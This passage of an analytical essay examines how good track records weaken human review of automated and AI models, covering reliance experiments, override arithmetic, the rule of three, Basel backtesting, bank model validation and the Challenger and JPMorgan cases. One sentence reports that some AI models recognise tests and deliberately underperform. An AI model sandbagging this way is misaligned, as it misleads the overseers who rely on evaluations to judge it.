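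Starke and Baber (2020), in *The effect of known decision support reliability on outcome quality*, tested how people use a system when they know how reliable it is. Thirty-six participants looked for financial fraud, first alone and then with a system that highlighted important information. The researchers told some that the system was 100% reliable, others that it was 90% or 80% reliable, and the rest nothing about its reliability. Only the "100%" group followed it systematically. Their median score rose to 100%, and they halved both their decision time and the number of sources they looked at. The other groups searched much as they had without the system, and their decisions were less accurate than its suggestions.

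The experiment is small, with about nine people in each group, but the jump between 90% and 100% is striking. Participants seem to have treated any admitted imperfection as a reason to rely on themselves. The "100%" group behaved as a complacent reviewer would, and this worked because the stated figure was true. Participants in another fraud study, *Drilling into dashboards*, were more flexible and adapted their decisions to the computer's stated confidence, although they also opened windows they didn't need.

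People can still rely too little on an aid when it is highly reliable. *Leaving money on the table* (2025) reports an experiment in which 127 people tried to detect a signal with and without an aid. Their use of the aid fell furthest short of the best possible strategy when the aid was most reliable. They did not increase their reliance on it enough as it improved.

In *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, Wiczorek and Meyer (2019) found only mixed support for the idea that people rely too little on a better aid because they are overconfident. They asked 80 students to pick out faulty products with help from an alarm that was either better or worse at the task than they were. Students with the better alarm relied on it too little and trusted it only about as much as they trusted themselves. But students with the worse alarm relied on it too much,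 and self-confidence had no effect on how much students relied on either alarm. Wiczorek and Meyer suspect that the students treated the alarm as a teammate whose opinion should count regardless of its quality, because nobody had settled who was responsible for what.

These findings seem to contradict the evidence of complacency, where people relied on automation too much. Part of the difference may come from what checking involves. In the flight simulations, people had to turn away from other work to check, and if they didn't look, they formed no view of their own. In the fraud and signal tasks, the evidence was in front of them, so they formed an opinion and then preferred it to better advice. A busy reviewer could make both mistakes, approving most items unread and wrongly overruling the model on the few they read. This explanation is incomplete, however, because the physicians who classified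 heart sounds formed correct opinions and then abandoned them.

### When an override helps

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) show in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* that people can improve on an AI that is more accurate than they are only if it is wrong in more than half of the cases where they override it. This assumes that the final decision differs from the AI's only when the person disagreed with it. Each override of a wrong answer then adds one correct decision, and each override of a right answer removes one.

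They applied this to seven clinical studies in which doctors gave a diagnosis, saw the AI's and then made a final decision. The last column of the table, calculated from their counts, shows how often doctors were right when they kept a diagnosis that differed from the AI's.

| Study | Doctors alone | AI alone | Doctors with AI | Overrides that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endoscopy, bleeding risk | 73% | 83% | 78% | 39% |
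| Heart traces (ECG) | 59% | 70% | 66% | 41% |
| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 46% |
| Endoscopy, inflammatory lesions | 78% | 81% | 80% | 49% |
| Endoscopy, ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 59% |
| Endoscopy, colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 79% |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 83% |

The combination beat both the doctors and the AI only in the last three studies, where the doctors were already at least slightly better than the AI. Campagner and colleagues describe the four failures as a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI erodes people's willingness to correct it. But their counts suggest that the doctors deferred too little to a better system. In the bleeding study, doctors kept their answer in 410 of 485 cases where they were right and the AI was wrong, so their independent judgement had not collapsed. They also kept their answer in 649 of 1,025 cases where they were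 wrong and the AI was right. The other three failures show the same pattern. The doctors had committed to an answer before seeing the AI's, which may have made them more stubborn, and the AI was simulated in all four studies.

Some evidence suggests that people would do better with practice. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues. The typical study gave participants about 30 cases in a single session and never told them the right answers. In the ten studies that did give feedback, the person and model together tended to do slightly better than the better of the person or the model alone (effect size 0.12), compared with slightly worse in the others (−0.17). Neither figure is clearly different from zero and no study varied the feedback experimentally,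 so this is only suggestive. Feedback also helps least where the model is best, since someone reviewing a model that errs once in 1,000 outputs will get very little feedback about its errors.

The condition is very hard to meet when a model is that good. The payment model gets 100 of every 100,000 payments wrong. A very good reviewer, who catches 90% of errors and wrongly rejects only 1% of correct payments, would stop 90 of those errors but also reject 999 correct payments, so only about 8% of the rejections would be right. If every rejection turned a correct payment into an error or an error into a correct payment, the reviewer would raise the number of errors from 100 to 1,009, made up of the 10 missed and the 999 introduced.

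But the company would care about the cost of the mistakes rather than that number. A wrong payment costs $10,000, while a wrongly rejected payment might mean a delay and a few phone calls, costing perhaps $500. At those prices the reviewer saves $900,000 and does about $500,000 of damage. An override is worth making if the chance that the model is wrong exceeds about one in 21, far below the one in two needed to improve accuracy. Accuracy counts every mistake equally, so it can make useful reviewers look harmful when some mistakes cost much more than others.

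Unequal costs don't make every reviewer worth using. The experts reviewing teaching videos had a false alarm rate of 10%. At that rate, wrong rejections would cost about $50 per check, which nearly cancels the $54 benefit in the version with the $5 million error, not counting the cost of the reviewer's time.

### Purposes other than average accuracy

Organisations also have reasons for review that an accuracy score doesn't capture. *Aiding Humans in Financial Fraud Decision Making* (2024) notes that regulations require people to make the final decision in fraud cases because of concerns about biased automated decisions and profiling. The cost-benefit argument can account for some of this concern if it uses each group's error rate instead of the average. Suppose a model's overall error rate is one in 1,000, and half of its errors fall on a group that makes up 1% of customers. The error rate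 for that group is then one in 20, and a check on one of its members is worth $450 instead of $9.

Responsibility is harder to put into the formula. In *Reliability or Ethics*, Söffker and Shyshova observe that designers often give people the final decision for legal, safety or moral reasons, and ask whether a less reliable decision-maker should have authority over a more reliable one. Someone should answer for a harmful decision, but that could be the manager who put the model into use and set its limits. It doesn't require a person to decide every case again. If In-Mind's suggestion is right, making reviewers personally responsible may even encourage harmful overrides, because they feel they have to contribute.

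People harmed by a decision also have a claim to be heard, whether or not the hearing improves average accuracy, though it often will. The psychologist Paul Meehl pointed out that a formula may predict very well whether someone will go to the cinema, but anyone who knows that the person has just broken a leg should ignore it. Someone contesting a decision is likely to bring that kind of information. Frances Walter's medical notes, for example, recorded details that an estimate from similar patients could easily miss. A reviewer with such evidence should be right much more often than one who only has a different hunch.

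Hearings take place only when someone objects, so they are compatible with less routine checking. But they are a poor substitute for routine checks when the people affected are too ill to object or don't know a model was involved, or when the answer comes too late, as it did for Walter.

### Where less checking is right

The argument for checking a reliable model less holds for outputs whose errors do little harm and are easy to reverse. An organisation that knows a model's errors are of this kind should stop collecting signatures on each output and stop inviting reviewers to overrule the model when they have no information it lacks.

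Even then, the company should not stop checking entirely, because many errors can occur at once. Suppose an update to the payment model makes 5% of payments wrong. If the company makes 100 payments a day and each error costs $10,000, it loses $50,000 a day. A reviewer who checks ten random payments a day would find a wrong one after a little more than two days on average. When the model is working normally, those checks cost the company about $27,500 a year more than they save, which is less than the faulty update would cost in one day.

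The argument fails where a rare error could be disastrous, but even then, checking everything may not be the best response. Suppose the company can tell that only the largest 2% of payments could cause the $5 million loss. Over 100,000 payments, checking them all costs $2 million and saves $5.4 million. Checking only the largest 2% costs $40,000 and saves about $4.5 million, which leaves the company more than $1 million better off than checking them all. Reviewers would also have far more time for each payment they checked.

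These savings depend on knowing where large losses can occur and how often the model errs there. The company's figure of one disaster in 100,000 payments is an estimate, and if the model has processed only 50,000 payments, its record may well contain no disasters.

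## What a good track record shows

If disasters happen once in 100,000 payments, as the company estimated, the chance of processing its 50,000 payments without one is about 61%. The managers would therefore probably see a clean record whether or not the model was safe, yet they may take that record as a reason to check the model less. How much a clean record proves depends on its length and on whether anyone would have noticed an error.

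### The rule of three

Suppose each output has the same probability *p* of being wrong, independently of the others. One output is right with probability 1 − *p*, so *n* outputs are all right with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The higher the error rate, the less likely a clean record becomes. The highest error rate that still gives a clean record a 5% chance is the solution of

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

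*p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*.

The rule of three, which the statistician James Hanley and a co-author published in 1983, puts the 95% upper bound on the error rate at about 3 in 1,000 after 1,000 outputs without an error. If the true rate were higher, the chance of seeing no errors would be less than 5%. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, gives the exact number of error-free trials needed to put the bound below a given rate: 29 for 10%, 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%.

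Surgeons needed the rule in the 1990s, when keyhole surgery was spreading and some of them claimed to have had no deaths or complications. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) applied the rule to published series of appendix and gallbladder operations. None of the series reported a major blood vessel injury that killed a patient or led to the loss of a limb. The true rate of such injuries could still have been as high as 4 in 1,000 or 12 in 100, depending on the series.

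For the payment company, 50,000 payments without a disaster give an upper bound of 6 disasters in 100,000, which is six times the company's own estimate. Bringing the bound down to the estimate would take 300,000 such payments, or 12 years at 25,000 payments a year.

However, the bound can mislead people who treat it as a best guess. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that deliberately cautious bounds can backfire when people use them to make decisions, and recommends combining the record with whatever else they know. Suppose the company's experience with similar systems counts as much as having seen one disaster in 100,000 payments. Adding the 50,000 clean payments gives an estimate of one in 150,000, a ninth of the upper bound. At that rate, catching disasters makes a check worth about $30. At the upper bound it would be worth $270, which could justify a much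 more expensive review than the company needs.

*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that pessimism accumulates when bounds are added together. If each of the ten steps in a process has run 1,000 times without an error, adding the ten bounds gives an upper bound of 3% on the error rate of the whole process. If these were 1,000 runs of the entire process, applying the rule directly gives 0.3%.

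These are good reasons to use outside knowledge when it exists. But the manager who decides which systems count as similar may also want to cut the review budget, so it seems sensible to report the bound alongside the estimate.

### Common errors and rare ones

A clean record can be strong evidence that a model doesn't make a certain error often. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much a clean safety test should change the odds between two possible rates of harmful answers. Suppose a model gives no harmful answers to 520 prompts. If the rate is either 1% or 0.5%, the result cuts the odds of the higher rate by a factor of about 14. If the rate is either 0.1% or 0.05%, it cuts them by only about a quarter.

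The payment company is in the second position. Its 50,000 clean payments barely help it decide whether disasters happen once in 100,000 payments or once in 200,000, even though the value of catching them is half as much at the lower rate. The same record would be overwhelming evidence against a rate of one in 1,000. As a model improves, its remaining errors tend to be ones that its record contains little information about.

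All these calculations assume independent trials. If a model either can or can't read a certain supplier's invoices, then 1,000 invoices from that supplier are closer to one trial than to 1,000. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) describes a similar problem in the safety results that AI developers publish. One OpenAI result came from repeated attempts at a single task. Anthropic counted tasks and allowed 30 attempts at each, while in a Gemini report the limit ranged from 5 to 30 attempts depending on the task. None of these counts can go straight into the rule of three. A reported 0% is even less useful when the number of trials is missing, and it may be a rounded 0.4%.

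Testers also tend to find some failures, fix them and carry on, so their record includes failures. For this situation, *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) offers a method that puts an upper bound on the probability that the next input will cause a kind of failure the testers haven't yet seen. They stop testing once the bound falls below a chosen threshold. In its simplest form, the method still assumes that inputs are independent and come from a source that doesn't change.

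### The Basel backtest

Banks can't apply the rule of three to their market-risk models, because even a perfect model should sometimes fail. These models estimate value at risk (VaR), here the loss that a bank should exceed on only one trading day in 100. A day with a larger loss is called an exception. Banks backtest a model, comparing its past predictions with what happened, by counting the exceptions over the last 250 trading days (about a year). A correct model produces 2.5 on average.

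The Basel Committee sets international standards for bank supervision. Its *Internal models approach* places a model with up to four exceptions in the green zone, with no penalty. Five to nine exceptions put the model in the amber zone, where the bank has to hold more capital. Ten or more put it in the red zone, where the capital requirement rises further and the supervisor may forbid the bank to use the model. The multiplier that sets the penalty is 1.50 in the green zone, rises from 1.70 to 1.92 in the amber zone and is 2.00 in the red zone. The bank also has to document and explain every exception.

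If exceptions are independent and each day has probability *p* of being one, the probability of exactly *k* exceptions is

C(250, *k*) × *p*ᵏ × (1 − *p*)²⁵⁰⁻ᵏ,

where C(250, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* days out of 250. For a correct model, *p* is 0.01, and the probability of exactly four exceptions is 158,882,750 × 0.01⁴ × 0.99²⁴⁶, or about 13.4%. The Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* publishes the results for models of different quality:

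| Exceptions in 250 days | Correct model (*p* = 1%) | Model that fails twice as often (*p* = 2%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.1% | 0.6% |
| 1 | 20.5% | 3.3% |
| 2 | 25.7% | 8.3% |
| 3 | 21.5% | 14.0% |
| 4 | 13.4% | 17.7% |
| Green zone (0 to 4) | 89.2% | 43.9% |

A model that fails twice as often as it should has a 44% chance of a green result and only a 3% chance of a red one. The test is much better at catching very bad models, since one that fails five times as often as it should gets a green result only 0.5% of the time.

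Suppose a supervisor thinks a model is equally likely to fail at the intended rate or at twice that rate. After a year rated green, there is still a 33% chance that the model fails at twice the intended rate.

A stricter cut-off would catch more bad models but also reject many correct ones. If the green zone ended at two exceptions, only 12% of models that produce exceptions twice as often as correct ones would pass, but 46% of correct models would fail the test. The Committee acknowledges that no single cut-off keeps both mistakes rare, so it has an amber zone, where supervisors should ask the bank for more information before they act.

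More data would help. Over 1,000 trading days, the Committee's method would limit the green zone to 14 exceptions, and a model with twice the expected failure rate would stay within that limit only about 10% of the time. But collecting that much data takes four years, during which the market and the bank's holdings are likely to change.

Countries are adopting this version of the test at different speeds. According to the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) .../... amending Regulation (EU) No 575/2013* (2026), Canada and Japan already apply the new market-risk standards. The EU will apply them from January 2027, with three years of relief. The United States proposed its version again in March 2026 without a starting date. Draft British regulations would let banks keep their existing models under the current approach until 2028, according to the law firm A&O Shearman.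 The American rule in force in August 2026, in the eCFR's *Risk-Weighted Assets—Market Risk*, uses the same 250 days and cut-offs, but its multipliers run from 3.00 to 4.00.

Although the backtest is weak, it has an advantage over most track records because a trading loss appears in the bank's accounts whether or not anyone has been checking the model.

### How less checking makes a model look better

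When an organisation learns about errors mainly from its reviewers, the model's apparent reliability depends on how hard they look. In a hypothetical case, a model gets 1% of its outputs wrong, and reviewers at first check every output and catch 80% of the errors. Management is pleased with the model and has reviewers check only half the outputs. The reviewers have also come to trust the model, and now catch only 50% of the errors in what they check.

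| Per 1,000 outputs | Full review | Reduced review |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs | 10 | 10 |
| Outputs reviewed | 1,000 | 500 |
| Catch rate in reviewed outputs | 80% | 50% |
| Errors found | 8 | 2.5 |
| Errors missed | 2 | 7.5 |

Someone who sees only the errors found will think the model has become about three times as reliable, although the model hasn't changed and the number of errors that get through has nearly quadrupled. Dividing the errors found by the number of outputs reviewed corrects for the reduced review but not for the reviewers' lower catch rate, so the model's apparent error rate still falls from 0.8% to 0.5%.

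The apparent improvement then becomes a reason to cut review again. If reviewers check only 100 of every 1,000 outputs and catch 30% of the errors in them, about three in four batches of 1,000 will have no reported errors. Closer review can also make a model seem worse. After an embarrassing failure, reviewers check more carefully and find more errors, even though the model's errors are now less likely to reach anyone.

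A fall in the number of errors found may mean that the model has improved, or that reviewers are missing more of its errors. To tell which, the organisation needs to know what share of errors reviewers catch, which it can measure by planting known errors in the work they check.

The catch rate also changes the rule of three. An error enters the record only if the model makes it and a reviewer catches it, which happens with probability *p* × *c*, where *c* is the catch rate. If reviewers find no errors in *n* outputs, the upper bound on *p* is about 3 ÷ (*n* × *c*). For 1,000 outputs, that is about 0.4% with a catch rate of 80%, and 0.7% with the 44% that experts achieved on the teaching videos. With the 13.6% that paid testers achieved with Anthropic's coding agent, it is 2.2%, about seven times the 0.3% bound for reviewers who catch every error.

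### Errors that surface without review

A bank that lends to someone who can't repay finds out when the payments stop, but it usually doesn't find out when it has refused someone who would have repaid. That applicant borrows elsewhere or goes without, and the refusal looks like any other in the bank's records.

Suppose a bank's model approves 700 of 1,000 loan applicants and 21 of those 700 default. The bank can see that 3% of its borrowers failed to repay, but not how many of the 300 people it refused would have repaid. Its loan records would be the same whether that number was 50 or 250. The model could even improve its visible record by refusing more people, because fewer of the remaining borrowers would default and the bank wouldn't notice the extra wrongful refusals. The bank could learn more by lending to a small random sample of the people the model rejects, but it would have to accept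 some losses.

Many other models have this asymmetry. Suppliers will complain when they are underpaid but may keep quiet when they are overpaid. An insurer that ends a patient's care too early may have a clean record unless the patient objects, as Frances Walter did. Even errors that do surface can take a long time to appear. A mortgage may run for years before the borrower defaults, and by then the bank may have replaced the model that approved it.

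Often no later event settles whether a generative AI model's output was right. A summary of a long document may omit something important without anyone discovering it. Informa Connect's *How to validate AI outputs without a right answer?* (2026) notes that organisations often use another model to judge such output, and that the judge may fail in the same ways as the model it judges. Any error that both models make will then be missing from the track record.

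### When an old record stops applying

Even a long, accurate record covers only the past, and conditions may change. In the first quarter of 2020, as the COVID-19 pandemic began, nine of the most important American banks averaged 6.3 backtesting exceptions each, which Abboud, Anderson and colleagues examined in *Banks' Backtesting Exceptions during the COVID-19 Crash* (2021). If a correct model's exceptions were independent, the chance of six or more in one quarter would be about one in 26,000.

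They concluded that the main cause was the market, not faulty models. Many prices moved further in a day than they had in the 2008 financial crisis. Even the best of several benchmark models would have had six exceptions on a simple mix of shares and bonds. Regulators first froze the multipliers, which would otherwise have raised the banks' capital requirements by about $3.3 billion. They later excluded all exceptions between 6 and 27 March.

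This was a reasonable way to avoid penalising banks for an extraordinary market, and regulators also worried that higher requirements would make banks lend less during a downturn. But the official count then left out three weeks in which losses repeatedly exceeded the models' estimates, and those weeks are needed to judge how the models will perform in the next crisis.

Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises banks, has warned that standard validation techniques assume stable conditions, so an AI model can do well in development and then behave differently in use (Ireland, 2025, *The PRA’s AI roundtable*). The PRA also found that several firms monitored their AI models only every six months, which it considered too slow.

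A track record may also not carry over to a new use. Informa Connect gives the example of a bank that approves a system for drafting, after which staff gradually start using it to inform decisions. When the system only wrote drafts, whoever edited them could correct a wrong figure, so its errors did little harm and may not have been recorded. According to the eCFR, American banks must notify their regulator when they plan to extend an approved market-risk model to another business line or type of product. Someone who starts pasting an AI system's answers into a different kind of report may not realise that anyone needs to be notified.

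Sometimes the model itself has changed. A company that rents an AI model from a vendor may have 10,000 clean outputs from a version that no longer exists. The vendor may have replaced the model without announcing it, or changed a safety filter or a default setting. Informa Connect recommends validating the system again after any of these changes.

The old record is still some evidence about a new version, since the new version often resembles the previous one and the vendor has presumably tested it. But the company could apply the rule of three to the updates themselves. If the vendor has made 20 updates and none has caused trouble, the upper bound on the chance that the next one will is about 14%. Thousands of clean outputs between updates do little to reduce that figure, because they are evidence about the versions that produced them.

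Test records have a further weakness, because some AI models can recognise when someone is testing them and, as Kaur notes, may deliberately underperform.

Finally, different models may fail on the same cases. Suppose a company uses two models to check the same invoices, and each is wrong about 1% of the time. Both will be wrong on about one invoice in 10,000 if their errors are independent, but on about one in 100 if they always fail on the same invoices. Without evidence about how the errors overlap, the calculation in *R-BED* shows only that the rate at which both are wrong is between zero and one in 100.

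Pooling the records of many users has the same problem. If 50 companies each have 1,000 clean outputs from one model, the combined 50,000 still include no example of a kind of invoice that none of the companies has received yet. If a change in tax law introduces that kind of invoice everywhere in the same month, the model may fail for all 50 companies at once.

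## Effective challenge in banks and how it weakens

A track record can't show how a model will handle a new kind of case, so someone has to examine how the model works. In banks, validators do this. They are specialists with time to study one model in depth, and they don't have to check hundreds of similar items a day, so lapses of attention should affect them less than other reviewers. A model's good results can still weaken their work by changing which questions they ask and whether anyone acts on their objections.

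### Effective challenge in 2011 and 2026

The term "effective challenge" comes from the Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), known as SR 11-7. It means expert criticism that can get a model changed, and the regulators wrote that it depends on incentives, competence and influence.

A validator needs competence, influence and good incentives, and can have two of these without the third. Someone who has never worked in lending may follow the mathematics of a credit model without noticing that it ignores how the bank's branches actually grant loans. A validator who does notice may be too junior to stop a launch that a senior manager wants. Even a skilled and senior validator has poor incentives if their bonus depends on the model going live on time. To improve incentives, the Federal Reserve recommended separating validators from developers, tying pay to the quality of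 reviews and encouraging staff to question decisions. It described independence as a way to improve incentives, "not an end in itself".

The regulators also suggested judging validators' influence by looking for actual cases where a validation led the bank to change a model or its use. This works if the models are mediocre, but a validator of good models may go years without finding anything serious. The bank then has no such cases from which to judge the validator's influence, just as it can't measure a reviewer's catch rate when there are no errors to catch.

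SR 26-2, the non-binding guidance of 2026, keeps the term but changes the conditions:

| | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Who challenges | Objective, informed parties | Objective experts |
| What they do | Identify limitations and assumptions, and produce changes | Evaluate model risk and make changes throughout the model's life |
| Conditions | Incentives, competence, influence | Expertise, independence, standing and influence |
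| Validators' pay and the bank's culture | Both named as ways to support challenge | Not mentioned |
| Review after approval | At least once a year | Timing depends on the model |
| Checking that code and data feeds work as designed | A separate step, "process verification" | No separate step |

The most important change is the shift from incentives to independence. Suppose a validator works in a separate department and has no stake in any launch, but managers judge the department by how many validations it completes. Each serious finding adds meetings and a follow-up review, so the validator does best by finding little. This validator can meet every condition in the new text and still have bad incentives by the standard of the old one. The Federal Reserve still mentions misaligned incentives in 2026, as an example of a conflict of interest between departments.

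Dropping the annual review is easier to defend, because a fixed schedule takes validators away from riskier models. Under the 2011 guidance, the yearly review could also "simply affirm" earlier work, so a bank could comply with a document that contained nothing new. But the schedule made someone look at models that showed no sign of trouble. Without it, a bank depends more on monitoring to detect when a model needs attention.

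### Examining the design

Suppose a bank has used a model for six years to estimate how likely applicants for car loans are to default, and its predictions have been accurate. Banks rarely publish validation reports, so there is little direct evidence of how validators' work changes as such a model ages. Regulators and insiders have described some of the ways validation weakens, and others are inferences.

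Validators begin by assessing what the regulators call conceptual soundness. They read the developers' documentation, question the choice of variables and data, and compare the method with alternatives. They also change the inputs, sometimes to extreme values, to see whether the estimates respond sensibly. Suppose the developers used data from years in which unemployment never rose above 6%. A validator might enter 10% and find that the predicted default rate rises only from 3% to 3.3%. That increase seems too small, so the developers would have to justify it or accept a limit on the model's use.

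The same question can seem academic after six accurate years, even if unemployment stayed below 6% throughout and the model's accuracy is therefore no evidence about what would happen at 10%. In 2011 the regulators called validation an important check in good times, when estimates of risk can become too optimistic, and warned that a model's users may think it safe simply because decisions based on it have turned out well. That warning was about users. Validators may also rely on past accuracy instead of examining assumptions, but this is an inference, plausible because complacency affects experts in other fields.

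Validators can also use the last report as a template for the next. This saves time, but the new validator is then likely to ask the same questions as the previous one. Suppose a validator who starts afresh has a 40% chance of noticing the unemployment problem. If three validators work independently, the chance that at least one notices it is 78%. If the second and third only update the first one's report, the chance stays close to 40%, although the file contains three signatures in both cases. The 2011 guidance allowed yearly reviews of this kind but recommended a full validation at fixed intervals. It is unknown how often validators reuse old reports without much new thought.

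### Comparing predictions with outcomes

Outcomes analysis compares the model's predictions with what borrowers did. Backtesting is one form of it. Validators may test whether the model gets the overall default rate right, and also whether the applicants it rates as riskier do in fact default more often. A model can pass one test and fail another, which is why the regulators recommended using several. For example, the car-loan model could have this record:

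| | Share of loans | Predicted defaults | Actual defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| New cars | 80% | 2.75% | 2.25% |
| Used cars | 20% | 4% | 6% |
| All loans | 100% | 3% | 3% |

The model's total is exactly right, but it predicts a third fewer defaults on used cars than occur. If the bank starts lending mostly to buyers of used cars, its losses will be far higher than expected. When the total looks good, validators probably search less hard for errors that cancel out, but this too is an inference.

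Validators may also compare the model with a benchmark, such as a vendor's model. The regulators warned in 2011 that a close match can give false comfort. For example, the vendor may also have built its model on data from years of low unemployment.

Even when validators find the used-car error, the bank may not correct it. The model's owner can reply that total losses are on target and promise a correction when the bank next rebuilds the model. If the validators close the finding because of that promise and the bank then postpones the rebuild, the error remains. According to *The loneliness of the model risk manager*, a 2026 comment article that draws on conversations with model risk executives, banks may note warnings from validators or internal auditors but rarely act urgently unless regulators step in. The article also reports that senior managers' attention often drifts elsewhere as long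 as nothing looks broken. The executives are anonymous and the article contains no figures, so it can't show how common this is.

### Monitoring after approval

In ongoing monitoring, the bank compares the model's performance with thresholds. The 2011 guidance recommended early-warning measures for models that make long-range forecasts. With car loans, for example, the bank could count borrowers who miss a payment in the first few months.

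The bank can also track its override rate, which is how often loan officers reject the model's estimate. The regulators advised in 2011 that a high rate often means the model needs revision, but the 2026 text no longer mentions overrides. A low rate, like a low count of errors found, may mean either that the model is performing well or that people are checking it less carefully.

A threshold can become useless if nobody revisits it. Suppose a bank investigates whenever the model's average error is more than 10% larger than in the previous year, and the error grows by 8% a year. The bank will never investigate, though after five years the error is 47% larger than at approval. If it compared each year's error with the error at approval, it would investigate in the second year. Fixed thresholds can go out of date too. If the bank now lends ten times as much as it did when it approved the model,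 the same percentage error costs ten times as much. The regulators expect banks to set thresholds, but there is little public evidence of how often banks reconsider them.

Finally, validators are scarce, and managers naturally send them to models that look troubled. McKinsey's *Evolving model risk management in the age of AI* reports that banks sort models into tiers, typically by financial impact, regulatory importance and complexity, and that some now validate lower-tier models only when something triggers it, rather than periodically. A good record may also help move a model into a lower tier or further down the queue, but this is an inference.

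Moving validators in this way is often sensible, since reviewing a sound and unimportant model achieves little. But the trigger for a review is usually a monitoring result, and if the threshold for that result is out of date, the model gets neither a scheduled review nor a triggered one.

### How standards drift

People can monitor a system attentively and still miss that it is deteriorating, because their standard has slipped. The sociologist Diane Vaughan described such a case in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). In January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch, killing its crew of seven, because the rubber rings that sealed a joint in one of its booster rockets had failed. Engineers had found hot-gas damage to such rings after several earlier flights, although the design allowed for none. Each time, they studied the damage, concluded that enough safety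 margin remained and recorded the risk as acceptable. They then judged later damage against what they had already accepted.

Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. She argued that managers had largely followed the rules, including those for documenting and approving exceptions, and rejected the popular explanation that they had knowingly broken rules to keep to the schedule. A bank's file on a model could likewise contain an approved explanation for every missed threshold while the model gets steadily worse.

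In *Challenger: Fine-Tuning the Odds Until Something Breaks* (1988), William Starbuck and Frances Milliken put more weight on success. They argued that repeated success makes managers more confident, so precautions look excessive and managers trim them until something fails. In a bank, validators might drop two of the ten tests they run on a model that has always passed. If the next year goes well, dropping two more seems just as safe, even though one good year is weak evidence that the first two were unnecessary.

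In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley tested how people respond to lucky escapes. Their participants, who included NASA staff, read about the manager of an unmanned space mission who had made questionable decisions under time pressure. The decisions were the same in every version, but the mission succeeded in one, failed in another, and in the third ran into a problem and was saved only by luck. Participants judged the manager about as favourably after the lucky escape as after the plain success, and less favourably after the failure. In another experiment, participants decided whether a simulated Mars rover should drive on when bad weather threatened. Those who knew the rover had come through earlier bad weather unharmed were more willing to take the risk.

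A bank can reasonably gain some confidence when it ignores a warning and no serious loss follows. Suppose the car-loan model misses a threshold and the bank leaves it alone. The bank thinks the chance that ignoring such a warning leads to a serious loss is either one in ten or one in 100, and considers the two equally likely. If no loss follows, the probability that the lower rate is correct rises from 50% to 52%. After five ignored warnings without a loss, it is 62%, which is far from proof that the threshold was too strict.

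The research on Challenger started from a disaster and worked backwards. An organisation that relaxed an overly strict standard and came to no harm would not have attracted the same study, so the case can't show how often drift ends badly. It is sometimes right to relax a standard. A bank has a good reason if it has learned something new about what the threshold protects against, and this is a much better reason than a quiet year since the last warning. For example, the bank might have learned that the missed payments behind a warning came from a fault in the payment system.

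### JPMorgan's value-at-risk model

A well-known failure of validation is a weaker example of complacency than it may seem. In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost about $6 billion on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies can repay their debts. The losses arose in its Chief Investment Office, which invested deposits the bank had not lent out. The bank's task force reported on the losses in January 2013, and a US Senate subcommittee published its report in March.

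In January 2012 the office's value at risk (VaR) exceeded its limit of $95 million and helped to push the whole bank over its limit. The bank temporarily raised the firm-wide limit while it waited for the office to finish a new VaR model. The new model took effect at the end of the month and brought the office back within its limit, although the office had not reduced its positions. According to the Senate report, the office's VaR fell from $132 million to $66 million with the change.

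The model's developer had never built a VaR model before. A separate group in the bank reviewed the model and noticed that staff ran the calculation by hand on spreadsheets, which the reviewers considered "error prone", but they approved it anyway. The office that wanted the model was supposed to automate the calculation and never did. The reviewers also did little backtesting of their own and relied largely on that office's results.

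An error in one formula lowered the VaR. Treasury & Risk's *Spreadsheet Snags* (2013) presents it as an example of a very common problem. The task force explained that the spreadsheet divided the change in a rate by the sum of the old and new rates, when it should have divided by their average. If a rate rises from 100 to 110, the correct result is 10 ÷ 105, or about 9.5%, but the spreadsheet gave 10 ÷ 210, or about 4.8%. Halving every movement makes a portfolio look much less volatile than it is.

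The error may not explain the whole fall in VaR, because the traders already thought the old model was too conservative and expected lower figures from the new one. That expectation also made the error harder to notice. The regulators had warned in 2011 that users are less likely to challenge a result that benefits them. In May 2012 the bank went back to the old model and restated the office's average VaR for the first quarter from $67 million to $129 million.

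The reviewers don't look complacent, since the new model had no track record to reassure them and they had noticed the weakness that mattered. The task force found some evidence that pressure from the office hurried their review, and thought this might have made them more willing to overlook the operational problems. They were competent enough to find the weakness but lacked either the influence or the incentive to insist on a correction. Telling them to be more alert would have achieved little. A rule that the bank could not use the model until the office had automated the calculation might have worked, as might running both models side by side and comparing each with actual losses. The 2011 guidance, which had been in place for more than nine months, recommended such a comparison for adjusted models.

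Complacency may have played a part elsewhere in the bank. The portfolio had made money in earlier years, and the office's risk committee met infrequently. The office's new chief risk officer was still learning the job while the traders built up their positions. Good results may explain why nobody had strengthened these controls sooner, though the task force also found that some risk managers didn't feel independent enough to challenge the office. The Senate subcommittee counted more than 330 breaches of the office's risk limits in the first four months of 2012, and found that the bank had often ignored them or raised the limit. This response resembles the normalisation of deviance, but it developed within months, and the people explaining the breaches away had much to gain.

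The 2026 guidance might make a similar error slightly easier to miss. Its definition of a model excludes simple arithmetic of the kind found in spreadsheets, although regulators singled out spreadsheets in 2011 as particularly prone to model risk. A VaR model would still count because it applies statistical theory. But the mistake was in the arithmetic, and the guidance no longer separately lists process verification, the step most likely to catch it.

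### What bankers report

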